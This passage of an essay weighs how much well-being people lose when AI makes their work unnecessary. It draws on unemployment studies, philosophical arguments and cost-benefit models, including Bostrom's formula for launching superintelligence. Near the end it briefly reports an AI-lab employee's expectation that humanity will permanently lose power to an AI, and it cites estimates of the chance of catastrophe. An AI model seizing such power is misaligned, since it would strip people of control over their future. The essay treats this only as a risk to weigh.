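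Hetschko and colleagues found that the average life satisfaction of 696 long-term unemployed people rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired, while that of 2,115 people who retired from a job stayed at about 7.2. After adjustment for health, income and other circumstances, unemployed men with no earlier spells out of work gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. Among women, only those who had also been unemployed earlier in life clearly gained.

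People who retired from unemployment remained less satisfied than other retirees, but most of that gap existed before they lost their last jobs. In an article for VoxEU, the three economists conclude that loss of identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. They argue that unemployed people stay unhappy because they still hope to work, and that they recover once they can give up that hope respectably.

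Retirement also brings other kinds of relief, because a pension is secure and pensioners do not have to apply for jobs or answer to an employment office. The economists adjusted for whether people had looked for work in the previous four weeks, but not for the security of a pension or for having to answer to an employment office. They also included only retirees who said they did not intend to work again, so people who resented being retired were less likely to be included.

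Even so, the finding suggests that universal obsolescence could hurt less per person than unemployment does now. A pathologist who loses her role while her neighbours still go to work falls short of what people expect of someone her age. If machines did all the work, nobody would expect her to work. A good work record does not seem to be necessary for the gain from retiring, since many of the unemployed people who retired had also been out of work earlier in life, and they gained too. This counts against the objection that retirees feel entitled to rest because they have earned it.

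If norms are the cause, unemployment should also hurt less where it is common. Using seven waves of a British panel survey, Clark found that unemployed people were better off when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or another household member was also unemployed. The effect was far stronger for men. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* uses annual surveys of about 9,000 men and 9,000 women from 1984 to 2006, and finds the effect for men but not for women.

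Other researchers have not found that losing a job hurts less when regional unemployment is high. One analysis of German and Swiss panel data up to 2010 found that it hurts just as much, and another, using German data, found that it hurts more. In the second analysis, however, people who felt stigmatised for living on public money suffered less where there was less pressure to earn a living.

The results may conflict because high regional unemployment has two effects. It makes being out of work more normal, but it also makes a new job harder to find, which frightens anyone who needs the money. Hetschko and colleagues mention a Swiss study that avoids this problem by using local votes in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits to measure the social norm to work more directly. The gap in well-being between employed and unemployed people was smaller where the norm was weaker. If everyone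 had a guaranteed income, the fear of not finding a job would largely disappear, but the relief from a weaker norm would remain.

Joblessness was normal in both the camps and Marienthal, and people still suffered from it, which is a reason for caution. A norm can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Most of the Rohingya men had grown up expecting to provide for a family, and two years in a camp had not changed that. The regional studies compare places where most people still had jobs, so applying them to a world where nobody does goes far beyond the data.

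### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In December 2022, the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. That figure includes abandoned accounts, and many people joined during the pandemic or after watching the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. Even so, it shows that superhuman engines have not stopped people from taking up the game.

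Go players have also improved since AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to estimate how more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 compared with the best alternatives. The quality of play rose significantly after superhuman programs arrived, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Similarly, pathologists might become better at reading slides by studying a machine's diagnoses, even if nobody needed them to read slides any more.

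The quality of players' moves doesn't measure their happiness, and the moves studied come only from people who kept playing. Lee Sedol's retirement is the best-known sign that some players lost their motivation. But he was 36 and had fallen out with the Korean players' association a few years earlier, so AI may not have been his only reason. Researchers would need to follow a whole generation of professionals, including those who quit, to find out how common his reaction was.

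Games such as chess give some reason to expect that people will keep doing difficult things after machines surpass them. They are much weaker evidence about the loss of being needed, because chess players live in a society that still needs them for other things, such as teaching.

### AI at work in 2026

Research on AI in the workplace is closer to the subject but rarely measures how much worse off anyone is. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well, 171 in all. The researchers compared the ratings with a patent-based index of how far AI could perform or speed up each task. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships and meeting people in person.

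At least three workers rated each task, which is a small sample. The researchers had language models estimate ratings for 10,131 tasks. Those estimates agreed moderately to highly with workers' ratings where both existed, but they are not additional evidence of how workers feel. The study mainly covers work done on computers. AI might also make an exposed task more enjoyable by handling the tedious parts.

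The same 202 workers also said which tasks they would like to hand over to AI. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) found in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* that the more pointless a task seemed, the more people wanted AI to do it. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived pointlessness raised that wish by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Workers would apparently welcome automation if they could choose what to automate. But technical progress and employers' interests largely determine which tasks are automated first, and some of those tasks are enjoyable.

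O'Neill and colleagues found that, across whole occupations, exposure has shifted towards more satisfying jobs. This shift now puts teachers, therapists and senior executives at risk. The researchers measured satisfaction and meaning by averaging answers to two survey questions from Payscale, a company that collects pay data. The 2013 exposure scores estimate how likely a computer is to take over a job, while the 2023 scores reflect how many of its tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Some of the change may therefore come from the new measure and not from the technology.

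*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports interviews with 21 staff who were already working with AI at a large Danish software company, about a year after it introduced the tools. The interviews revealed five kinds of problem: anxiety about accountability, disruption of the staff's identity as craftsmen, loss of meaning and satisfaction, heavier mental workload, and distress about the future. Few of the staff opposed AI, so people can evidently welcome a tool and still lose something by using it.

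Of these, the damage to craft identity and the loss of meaning are clearly obsolescence costs. The anxiety about accountability and the extra workload are not, because they arise from the company still needing its engineers to check the AI's code and answer for its mistakes. Both might disappear if AI became good enough to work without the engineers. Distress about the future is harder to classify because it may include fear of losing one's salary.

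The interviews cannot show how common or severe any of this is. All 21 interviewees volunteered, and they applied through the director of the company's AI programme, who was one of the 21. Nineteen had worked in software for at least ten years. They had built their careers before these tools existed and probably had more to lose than a new graduate.

Occupations may also differ in whether AI raises or lowers people's standing. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in early 2024. Those in IT and healthcare expected better hours but feared that the public would think AI did most of their work. Waiters, cooks and other service workers did not expect better hours but thought that working with AI would raise their status. These were predictions, made when AI could do far less than it can now.

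### A range for the loss

The workplace studies do not provide a figure in life-satisfaction points, so any estimate has to rest on the trial and the panel surveys.

| Comparison | Source | Difference in life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Work and equal cash, Rohingya refugees | Hussam and colleagues | Work higher by about 0.1 after conversion; could be zero |
| Unemployed and employed people | What Works Wellbeing | Unemployed lower by about 0.5 |
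| The same men in and out of work, adjusted for income | Hetschko and colleagues | Lower by 0.29 to 0.64 when unemployed |
| The same women in and out of work, adjusted for income | Hetschko and colleagues | Lower by 0.16 to 0.25 when unemployed |
| Long-term unemployed people before and after retiring | Hetschko and colleagues | Higher by 0.35 after retiring |
| Employed people before and after retiring | Hetschko and colleagues | No change |

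Adults who lose their work but keep their income plausibly lose 0.1 to 0.6 points per person per year. The lower figure comes from the trial and the upper one from the estimate for German men. The four German estimates for unemployment average about 0.3, which is a reasonable middle value. This average includes people who would be glad to leave their jobs and people who would be devastated.

The range applies to the first years after the loss, among people who grew up expecting to work. If expectations changed, the loss could shrink towards zero, as it seems to for people who retire. None of the studies followed anyone who grew up in a society without work, so they provide no estimate for later generations.

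The true loss could also be larger than 0.6. The unemployed people in these surveys had usually lost one job in an economy that still needed workers, and the rest of their lives was intact. In the camps, much of the benefit of work seemed to come from feeling valuable to one's family. In a deeply redundant world, people might lose that feeling at home too, and no survey has covered a situation like that.

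The satisfaction scale itself has problems. People judge their satisfaction against what they think a good life looks like, and that standard could change along with the world. Someone in 2050 might answer "seven" because everyone she knows lives as she does, although she would have answered "five" if she remembered having a career. Today, social pressure can distort answers in the other direction, as when an unemployed man reports a low score partly because he thinks he ought to be dissatisfied.

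Life satisfaction may also be a poor measure of purpose. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson shows that people in richer countries report higher life satisfaction, but people in poorer countries are more likely to say their lives have an important purpose or meaning. She cites earlier research that attributes this difference to religion. A Japanese government survey asks people about *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living. Their answers depend less on income than life satisfaction does, and more on volunteering and community life. AI could therefore make people richer and more satisfied without replacing the purpose they had found in their jobs.

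However, Stevenson also cites evidence that low-income workers feel a greater sense of purpose after they retire. If so, the loss of purpose would fall mainly on people with interesting, well-paid work, such as pathologists, and many others might gain.

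## Whether the loss counts as a reason against building

Even a drop of 0.1 points in life satisfaction per person would add up to a large loss across millions of people. But people suffer many losses that nobody thinks anyone has a duty to prevent, as when a shop loses customers to a better one. There are four main arguments for treating the loss from obsolescence the same way: that losing competitors have no right to be spared, that the wish to stay needed is a bias, that later generations will not mind, and that withholding a cure to keep doctors busy would be monstrous.

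An argument of this kind might show only that the pathologists have no right to stop the laboratory. To exclude their loss from the decision, it would have to show that the loss has no weight.

### Losing to a better competitor

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may interfere with what a person does only if it harms the interests of others. He added that such harm does not always justify interference. Anyone who succeeds in "an overcrowded profession, or in a competitive examination" benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Society gives the losers no right, legal or moral, to be spared this, and it steps in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Applied to the pathologists, the argument is:

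1. A laboratory that releases a better pathology system harms pathologists only by outdoing them.
2. It is better for everyone in general if people can compete without worrying about disappointing their rivals.
3. So competitors who lose fairly have no right to be spared the loss.
4. So the laboratory need not count the pathologists' loss.

The last step does not follow. A woman may have every right to open a bakery opposite her brother's, but she should still consider how it would affect him. Mill's reason for the second premise is the "general interest of mankind", which includes the interests of the losers. He counted their disappointment and judged that the gains from competition were usually greater. If the losses were far larger in a new case, the same reasoning could favour interference.

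Mill did not think sellers had a special liberty to sell, either. He regarded trade as a social act that society may in principle regulate, and he thought most restrictions on producers were wrong only because they do not work. He held that a government infringes the buyer's liberty when it bans a product outright. A hospital that wanted the pathology system could therefore appeal to its own freedom more easily than the laboratory could.

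Economists make a similar argument about pecuniary externalities, which are harms that reach others only through changed prices or demand. Suppose a hospital pays a pathologist $100 to read a slide, and a machine can do it equally well for $10. The hospital saves $90. The pathologist loses her $100 fee but gets her time back, and if she can sell that time elsewhere for $70, she is only $30 worse off. The gain exceeds the loss by $60. Economists usually exclude such losses when judging whether a change is efficient, because the buyer gains at least as much money as the seller loses.

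This calculation assumes that the pathologist loses only her fee. The hospital saves that fee, but she also loses a sense of purpose that nobody else gains. Status is more like money, since some of hers may pass to the engineers who built the machine. If the work is worth $40 a slide to her beyond the pay, the overall gain falls from $60 to $20. If it is worth $65, the machine leaves people $5 worse off in total.

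An economist could reply that she would then lower her price. If doing the work is worth $65 a slide to her, she would accept as little as $5, because the two add up to the $70 she could earn elsewhere. She would undercut the machine and keep her job, and her price would already reflect her love of the work, so no one would have to weigh it separately. People do make such offers, as in the Bangladesh trial, where most of the Rohingya refugees were willing to work for nothing.

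But a pay cut cannot preserve everything she values. The hospital could replace her at any time for a few dollars a slide, so she would no longer be needed in the way that matters to Lederman. The machine's existence is enough to cause that loss, whatever the hospital pays her. When a pathologist leaves, the others also lose a colleague and the trainees lose a teacher, and no one's wage reflects those losses.

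The calculation also assumes that the pathologist can find other work. Mill's disappointed candidate can sit another examination, and the post he missed at least goes to another person. If superintelligence took almost every post, neither would be true.

Mill saw that the case for machinery depends on how quickly it arrives. In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he imagines a farmer who spends 2,000 quarters of corn a year on labourers and harvests 2,400, a profit of 20%. One year, the farmer has half the labourers make a permanent improvement to the land, and afterwards he needs only half as many. Even if the harvest falls to 1,500 quarters, his yearly profit rises to 500, or 25% of his original outlay. He is richer, but there is less corn and half the labourers have lost their work.

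Mill thought such cases were rare because improvements came gradually and investors paid for them out of new savings. Printing put copyists out of work, but it soon employed more compositors and pressmen than there had been copyists. If machinery ever spread fast enough to seriously reduce the funds for employing people, he thought legislators would have to slow it down. Even when total employment did not fall, he considered nothing a "more legitimate object of the legislator's care" than the workers whom progress had sacrificed to other people's gains. Mill was writing about lost income, but obsolescence cost also stays small only if change is slow and new roles appear.

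People still disagree about whether those conditions will hold. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In one comparison, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the displacement would correct itself without government policy, and about whether a change that is good on average can still call for such a policy. Evidence could settle the first disagreement, but the second is about values. Mill thought that a change that is good on average can still call for government policy.

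The competition argument is good when AI displaces one profession and leaves others open. The pathologists have no right to block the system, and society should help them move into other work. The argument is much weaker when no other work is open to them.

### The reversal test

Perhaps people want to stay needed only because they are used to it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The survey offered both groups six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable supply that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their own supply, and under 6% wanted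 the more reliable one.

The two philosophers propose a test for this bias. When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one available nearby. Very few levels of anything are ideal, so it would be a surprising coincidence. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people do not want to raise but hardly anyone wants to lower. The same reasoning can be applied to how much people need one another's effort:

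1. People who fear obsolescence think it would be bad if human effort became less necessary than it is today.
2. Hardly any of them want to make it more necessary, for example by abolishing antibiotics so that the sick would need more nursing.
3. So they must believe that today's level is about right.
4. Today's level depends on which machines people happen to have invented so far, and nobody chose it to give people a purpose.
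5. Unless they can explain the coincidence, status quo bias is the likely reason for their fear.

The second premise is hard to deny. Bostrom and Ord found the same pattern in a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics on extending life. The council worried that a much longer life might be worth less to the person living it, and wondered whether people already lived too long. It then said it would not want to shorten lives, and did not pursue the question.

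The third premise is weaker, because someone can oppose a very large reduction without thinking that today's level is ideal. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best. Superintelligence could reduce the need for human effort almost to nothing. Someone might reasonably think that life would be better with half as much necessary work as now, but worse with none. The test is therefore a good challenge to people who oppose even a small further reduction in necessary work, but not to those who oppose only its near elimination.

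Bostrom and Ord also discuss how a defender of the status quo could meet the challenge, for example by pointing to transition costs. The metric system is better than American units, but switching might be so expensive that the United States is right not to do it. Pathologists who have trained for fifteen years would bear a similar transition cost. But transition costs occur only once, while the benefits continue, so these costs are usually a better reason to slow a change than to refuse it permanently.

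Another possible defence is that evolution has already set the amount of mutual need at a good level. People evolved in small groups that presumably depended on everyone's effort, which might explain why it hurts to be useless. Bostrom and Ord reply to arguments like this that evolution favours reproduction over happiness and that modern life is very different from life in the Pleistocene. In any case, the argument would support the level of mutual need in a band of hunter-gatherers, which was probably much higher than in a modern city.

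A person can also pass the test by wanting to move in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should have less influence over what their children are like, and he seems to think they already have too much. Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass. Someone who thinks people already need one another too little because of washing machines and self-service checkouts would be equally consistent, but few people would want to give up those machines.

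A second version of the test takes transition costs and the other defences into account. Suppose a new disease doubles the amount of nursing a country needs. The country builds robots to do the extra work, and its human nurses carry on as before. Ten years later the disease dies out, and the robots could now do all the nursing. If the country should not scrap them so that people have to nurse again, Bostrom and Ord would see a strong case for having built the robots even if there had been no disease.

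Most people would probably keep the robots. Their choice would be less certain if the disease had doubled every kind of work, so that the robots left over at the end could do everything. Lederman's hardline pessimists would want to scrap at least some of them. So in this version too, the answer is clear for one profession but uncertain for all of them. Clarke (2016), another philosopher, argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of meeting the challenge and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

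### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He thought that cheerfully destroying a fine statue to make a slightly better one would treat the first as a mere container for beauty. Cohen did not regard the bias as absolute. A review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for it: a thing can matter because of its relationship to particular people, it can matter because it is the particular valuable thing it is, and people should accept some things as given rather than try to reshape everything.

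Human pathology could qualify on each of these grounds. It is part of many people's lives, it is a particular tradition with its own methods and standards, and someone might think that a society should not treat all its practices as replaceable. Cohen's view also offers a direct answer to the reversal test, because a person can want to keep existing skilled work without wanting to create more of it or believing that today's amount is ideal.

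Nebel (2021) raises a problem for this view in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*. Suppose All Souls, the Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, admitted undergraduates, hosted children's birthday parties and became a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to reverse the changes. But if the changed college still had some value of its own, a principle of preserving existing valuable things would give some reason to keep it as it was now, and no reason to restore it. In pathology, the principle would favour keeping the human practice until machines replaced it, and then keeping any valuable practice that had developed around the machines.

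Nebel discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that people have reason to preserve a valuable thing if they themselves value it. Pathologists would then have a reason to preserve pathology, but an engineer who didn't care about it would not, although the engineer could still care about the pathologists. Nebel prefers a version covering valuable things that can be better or worse off. This clearly includes pathologists, but it would include pathology only if something can be good or bad for a craft.

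It may also be possible to explain Cohen's examples without his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their consequences can treat a thing's historical significance as valuable in itself. They would then weigh a craft's long history along with everything else. Sass allows that people may still have stronger reasons to preserve such things than to create new ones.

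Even if Cohen is right, his principle rarely requires a laboratory to withhold a machine. A society could pay some pathologists to keep practising and teaching. They would no longer be necessary, but they were necessary because people got cancer and had no better way to find it, and neither of those conditions is worth preserving. Cohen's principle is more relevant where releasing a machine would break up the practice itself, as happened to the game decompilers.

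### People who never knew anything else

A child born after the change would have no career to lose, so the whole cost might be transitional:

1. A loss counts against a choice only if it makes someone's life worse.
2. People born after the change will never have had work that others needed, so they will not miss it.
3. Going without something does not make your life worse if you do not miss it.
4. So the loss will end with the people who remember working.

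Bostrom and Ord mention evidence that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. Obsolescence may therefore trouble even people alive today for less time than they expect. But people do not generally get used to long-term unemployment unless they retire.

The third premise is the weak point, because people can adjust their wants to fit what they can get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to be content with very little, so their contentment doesn't prove that they are doing well. A girl whose parents never let her go to school may not want to go, but she is still missing something. Similarly, people born into a world run by superintelligence might report high life satisfaction and still lack something important.

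However, nobody thinks people today are deprived because they cannot drive a team of oxen. The schoolgirl's case is different because education would have been good for her whether or not she wanted it. To show that later generations would be like her, one would first have to show that being needed is also good for people whether or not they want it. Lederman's view of service implies that it is. If a life goes well just because it is pleasant or the person gets what they want, then being needed is not good in this way, and the third premise is close to the truth.

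The idea of adaptive preferences can also cast doubt on the value people place on work. Nearly everyone in history has had to work, so people may have learned to prize being needed because they had no alternative. Their dread of obsolescence today would then be as poor a guide to what is good for them as their contentment with it in the future.

So the adaptation argument does not affect the loss to people alive now. Whether later generations would lose anything depends on which theory of a good life is correct, and satisfaction surveys cannot settle that. A developer who is unsure would have reason to give later generations' possible loss some weight, but less than a measured loss.

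### Withholding a cure

If the pathology system would find cancers that doctors miss, the obvious objection to delaying it is that patients would die. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) describes how AI executives use this argument on a larger scale. If superintelligence really can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die". As an argument about obsolescence, it becomes:

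1. A system could save people who will otherwise die.
2. To withhold it so that doctors stay needed would be to let those people die for the doctors' benefit.
3. Nobody may let people die just so that others can keep their sense of purpose.
4. So obsolescence cost can never justify withholding such a system.

This is a very strong argument when the cure exists and patients are waiting for it. It does not require weighing lives against purpose, or comparing each patient's complaint with each doctor's. A doctor who asked the laboratory to wait would also undermine her own case. Her work was worth doing because it helped patients, and she would be asking for some of them to die so that she could go on helping the rest.

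The Center for Humane Technology and its guest, the physician Emilia Javorsky, dispute the first premise. In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, Javorsky argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. If she is right, delaying superintelligence would cause fewer deaths than its developers suggest, but withholding a cure that worked would be no more acceptable.

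Teslo (2026), who has a background in biology, thinks curing disease is a noble aim but argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that the "vague promise" of it is not worth a "permanent deprecation of most humans' existence". Teslo leaves open whether AI will cure cancer and whether people face such a trade-off, and focuses on why technology leaders treat a cure as the one benefit that could make up for almost anything. Teslo's explanation is that modern societies have become good at talking about health and comfort but have lost much of their language for dignity and purpose.

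Teslo cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans as evidence that people care about more than their pay. Sixty-four per cent were worried that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. In other polling, Americans overwhelmingly preferred a policy of creating well-paid jobs to one of giving people money. That preference fits Teslo's interpretation but is not conclusive, because the proposed jobs were well paid and people may doubt that a government would keep up the payments.

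Teslo opens with a line from the American general John Stark, "Death is not the worst of all evils." A person can sensibly believe this about their own death, but it is much harder to justify someone else's death this way. A patient with cancer has not agreed to die so that doctors can keep their sense of purpose. Teslo's argument therefore fails if the choice is between curing one disease and preserving one profession.

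The argument is stronger at the scale Teslo has in mind. If superintelligence made nearly everyone unnecessary, the patients it cured would be among those who lost their purpose. Most people would then be choosing for themselves between a somewhat higher risk of dying from disease and a life in which nobody needed them. A healthy thirty-year-old might reasonably accept the risk. Someone who already has cancer would probably choose differently, and could fairly object to the thirty-year-old deciding for both of them.

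Some of the worries in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) are about loss of control rather than obsolescence. Teslo describes talking to an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected humanity to lose power permanently to an AI, which would be benevolent if humanity was lucky. The employee did not want this, but thought it much better than everyone dying.

The rescue argument also weakens when nobody urgently needs the result. If a laboratory delayed publishing a proof about prime numbers for a year, or chose not to release the finished code of an old racing game, mathematicians or players would have to wait, but nobody would die. Those delays matter, but a fairly small loss of purpose among mathematicians or hobbyists could outweigh them. Many uses of AI fall between these cases and lifesaving ones. A program that drafts wills for people who cannot afford a lawyer seldom saves a life,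 but it does them more good than a program that writes crosswords.

A result that nobody needs today may become useful later. Even so, a developer can separate urgent from non-urgent benefits more easily when deciding which results or uses to release, one at a time, than when deciding whether to build a general-purpose system.

In another respect, though, the rescue argument is weaker against a refusal to build, because declining to build a machine that might one day find a cure is different from locking away a finished one. Governments pay for roads and concert halls with money that could have gone to medical research, and hardly anyone accuses them of letting patients die. Perhaps they should spend more on research. But if people may sometimes put other goods ahead of a chance of future cures, they could also consider obsolescence cost when deciding what to build.

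### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The case for building useful machines doesn't necessarily extend to every more powerful machine. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosophy paper from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, makes this point about risk. It accepts that there are good reasons to develop AI that matches people at most tasks, such as relieving them of dangerous work and drudgery, and that these could justify some risks. But it concludes that the same reasoning does not carry over to superintelligence.

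According to the paper, intelligence has many dimensions, so a machine could be far better than people at some things and still lack what a particular problem requires. An all-round superintelligence might be impossible to build in time to help, and a more limited one might lack the necessary abilities. Poverty and climate change also persist partly because people will not act together, and a cleverer plan would not necessarily change that. The benefits are therefore too uncertain to justify worsening climate change by speeding up AI development.

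The paper, which draws on research up to 2024, argues that there is no good reason to assume that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity. That claim has dated badly, since in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. The point about cooperation has held up better, because a climate treaty, unlike a proof, needs people's consent.

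The cost in the paper is climate risk, but it is worth making the same comparison for obsolescence, weighing the extra good from the next step against the extra loss. Human-level AI might already provide most of the relief from drudgery, along with many medical advances. The case for superintelligence would then depend on the further cures and discoveries that only it could provide.

But much of the loss from human obsolescence would also come before superintelligence. The paper lists replacing human workers cheaply among the possible benefits of human-level AI. A machine could take over from most pathologists if it were about as good as they are and cost less. With superintelligence, the very best people would lose their roles too, and humans might lose the feeling that they were still taking part in discovery. A society that wanted to keep most people's work necessary would have to act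 before superintelligence was close, because by then it would already have made the decisions that mattered most to those people.

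## Adding the loss to a calculation of benefits and risks

A decision-maker who accepts that human obsolescence is a loss still has to compare it with cures, cheaper services and the danger of a catastrophe. One approach is to express them all in the same unit and add them up. British officials can do this with life satisfaction, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) does it with years of life. Neither method was designed to account for obsolescence, but both could include it.

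### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Two people who each lose half a point for a year lose one WELLBY between them. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal supplementary Green Book guidance*, which the Treasury published in 2021, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a million people lost 0.5 points for a year, which is about the usual gap between unemployed and employed people, the loss would be:

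1,000,000 × 0.5 × £13,000 = £6.5 billion

Using the Treasury's range gives a total of £5 billion to £8 billion. The size of the loss is more uncertain than the price. If people kept their income and lost between 0.1 and 0.6 points, the total could be from £1.3 billion to £7.8 billion.

The official figure has not changed since 2021. According to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance. Reeves pointed to the 2021 version and did not announce a new one. But researchers adjust the figure for inflation. *The C-WELLBY* (2025), a report on measuring children's well-being, uses £15,920 in 2024 prices, which would raise the £6.5 billion to about £8 billion.

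The price is a compromise between two kinds of evidence. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower end of the range matches, as closely as possible, the value the Treasury already placed on a year of life in good health. The upper end comes from academic estimates of what people would pay to be more satisfied with their lives.

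Suppose a country has 2,000 pathologists, and the new system would give patients 1,000 extra years of life annually. If patients rate their lives at 7, and a life at 0 is no better than being dead, the patients gain 7,000 WELLBYs a year. Even if each pathologist loses 0.6 points, the top of the range, the pathologists lose only 1,200 in total. Each would have to lose 3.5 points for the losses to match the gains. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending and regulation, calls this break-even point a "switching value". Officials can judge whether the loss could plausibly be that large without knowing its exact size.

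Government departments must follow the Green Book when they propose significant spending, and they also use it to assess regulations. It would therefore apply if the health service bought the pathology system or if ministers wanted to license it, but not if a private laboratory decided to release it. The Green Book covers only effects on UK residents, so effects on pathologists in other countries would not count.

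The Green Book accepts that unemployment lowers well-being by more than the lost income explains. But it tells officials to assume, in general, that anyone a project hires will leave another job to take it. An official who reasoned the same way about redundancies would assume that a pathologist who lost her job would soon find other work, and would leave out most of her loss. That would be a serious mistake if AI were replacing workers everywhere.

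The 2021 guidance also warns that well-being data may be a poor basis for valuing a change that has never happened in any form, and universal obsolescence would be such a change. The guidance has no standard price for changes in how worthwhile people feel their lives are, so a calculation in WELLBYs could leave out purpose altogether.

### The condition for launching superintelligence

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them, but an unsuccessful one might kill everybody. He adopts a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist or will exist whichever option is chosen, and he considers only people alive now.

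His simplest model has two options: launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 more years to live without it. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years.

If someone's risk of death is the same every year, their remaining life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk. A yearly risk of 2.5%, for example, gives 40 years. Let m₀ be the yearly risk before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch. Bostrom multiplies the years by a quality weight, a number for how good a year of life is, which is q₀ before and q₁ after. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, the two options are worth:

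- Never launching: q₀/m₀
- Launching now: (1 − x) × q₁/m₁

Launching is better when the second is larger than the first, which is true when:

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

If life is equally good before and after, the fraction is 40 divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. Launching would then increase people's life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

### Entering a lower quality of life

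In his examples, Bostrom assumes that life after a successful launch would be at least as good as life now. But his formula works for any positive weights, so an obsolescence cost can be included by setting q₁ lower than q₀. In the table, only the 97% and 33% at equal quality are Bostrom's. The other percentages come from putting lower weights into his formulas.

| Quality of life afterwards (now = 1) | Highest acceptable risk if life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | The same, if later years count for less (3% a year) | Highest acceptable risk if life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years |
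|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.91 | 97% | 39% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 30% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 94% | Not worthwhile at any risk | Not worthwhile at any risk |
| 0.1 | 71% | Not worthwhile at any risk | Not worthwhile at any risk |

The weight of 0.91 represents a fall in life satisfaction from 7 to 6.4, the top of the estimated range. If people live for 1,400 years, this fall makes almost no difference to the acceptable risk. Even a life a tenth as good as today's would be worth a 71% risk, because 1,400 years at a tenth of today's quality are equivalent to 140 years at today's quality.

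The loss matters much more if superintelligence adds only 20 years, extending remaining life from 40 years to 60. Sixty years at a weight of 0.67 are worth the same as 40 years at today's quality, so below that weight it would be better not to launch even if there were no danger. Life satisfaction would have to fall from 7 to about 4.7 to reach that point, a drop roughly four times the largest loss in the range.

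The third column uses a discount rate, which gives a benefit less weight the later it comes. At Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. At this rate, launching stops being worthwhile when quality falls below 0.56.

Judging whether an obsolescence cost could ever change the decision requires an estimate of the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies race for 18 months from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts, and a 40% chance if they must first make a documented case that their systems are safe.

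If catastrophe means that everyone dies, the 75% risk is acceptable only in the table's cases with 1,400-year lives and no discounting, and not even there if life becomes only a tenth as good. With discounting, the 40% risk is just acceptable if life stays as good as it is now, but not if quality falls to 0.91. So a loss of the size found in surveys could change whether a risk is acceptable, but only when the risk is already close to the limit.

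The weight q₁ covers everything about life afterwards, including better health, more money and more free time. If these improvements doubled the quality of life and obsolescence subtracted 0.1, the weight would be 1.9. With a life expectancy of 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 67% to 65%. Obsolescence makes q₁ lower than q₀ only if it outweighs all the improvements.

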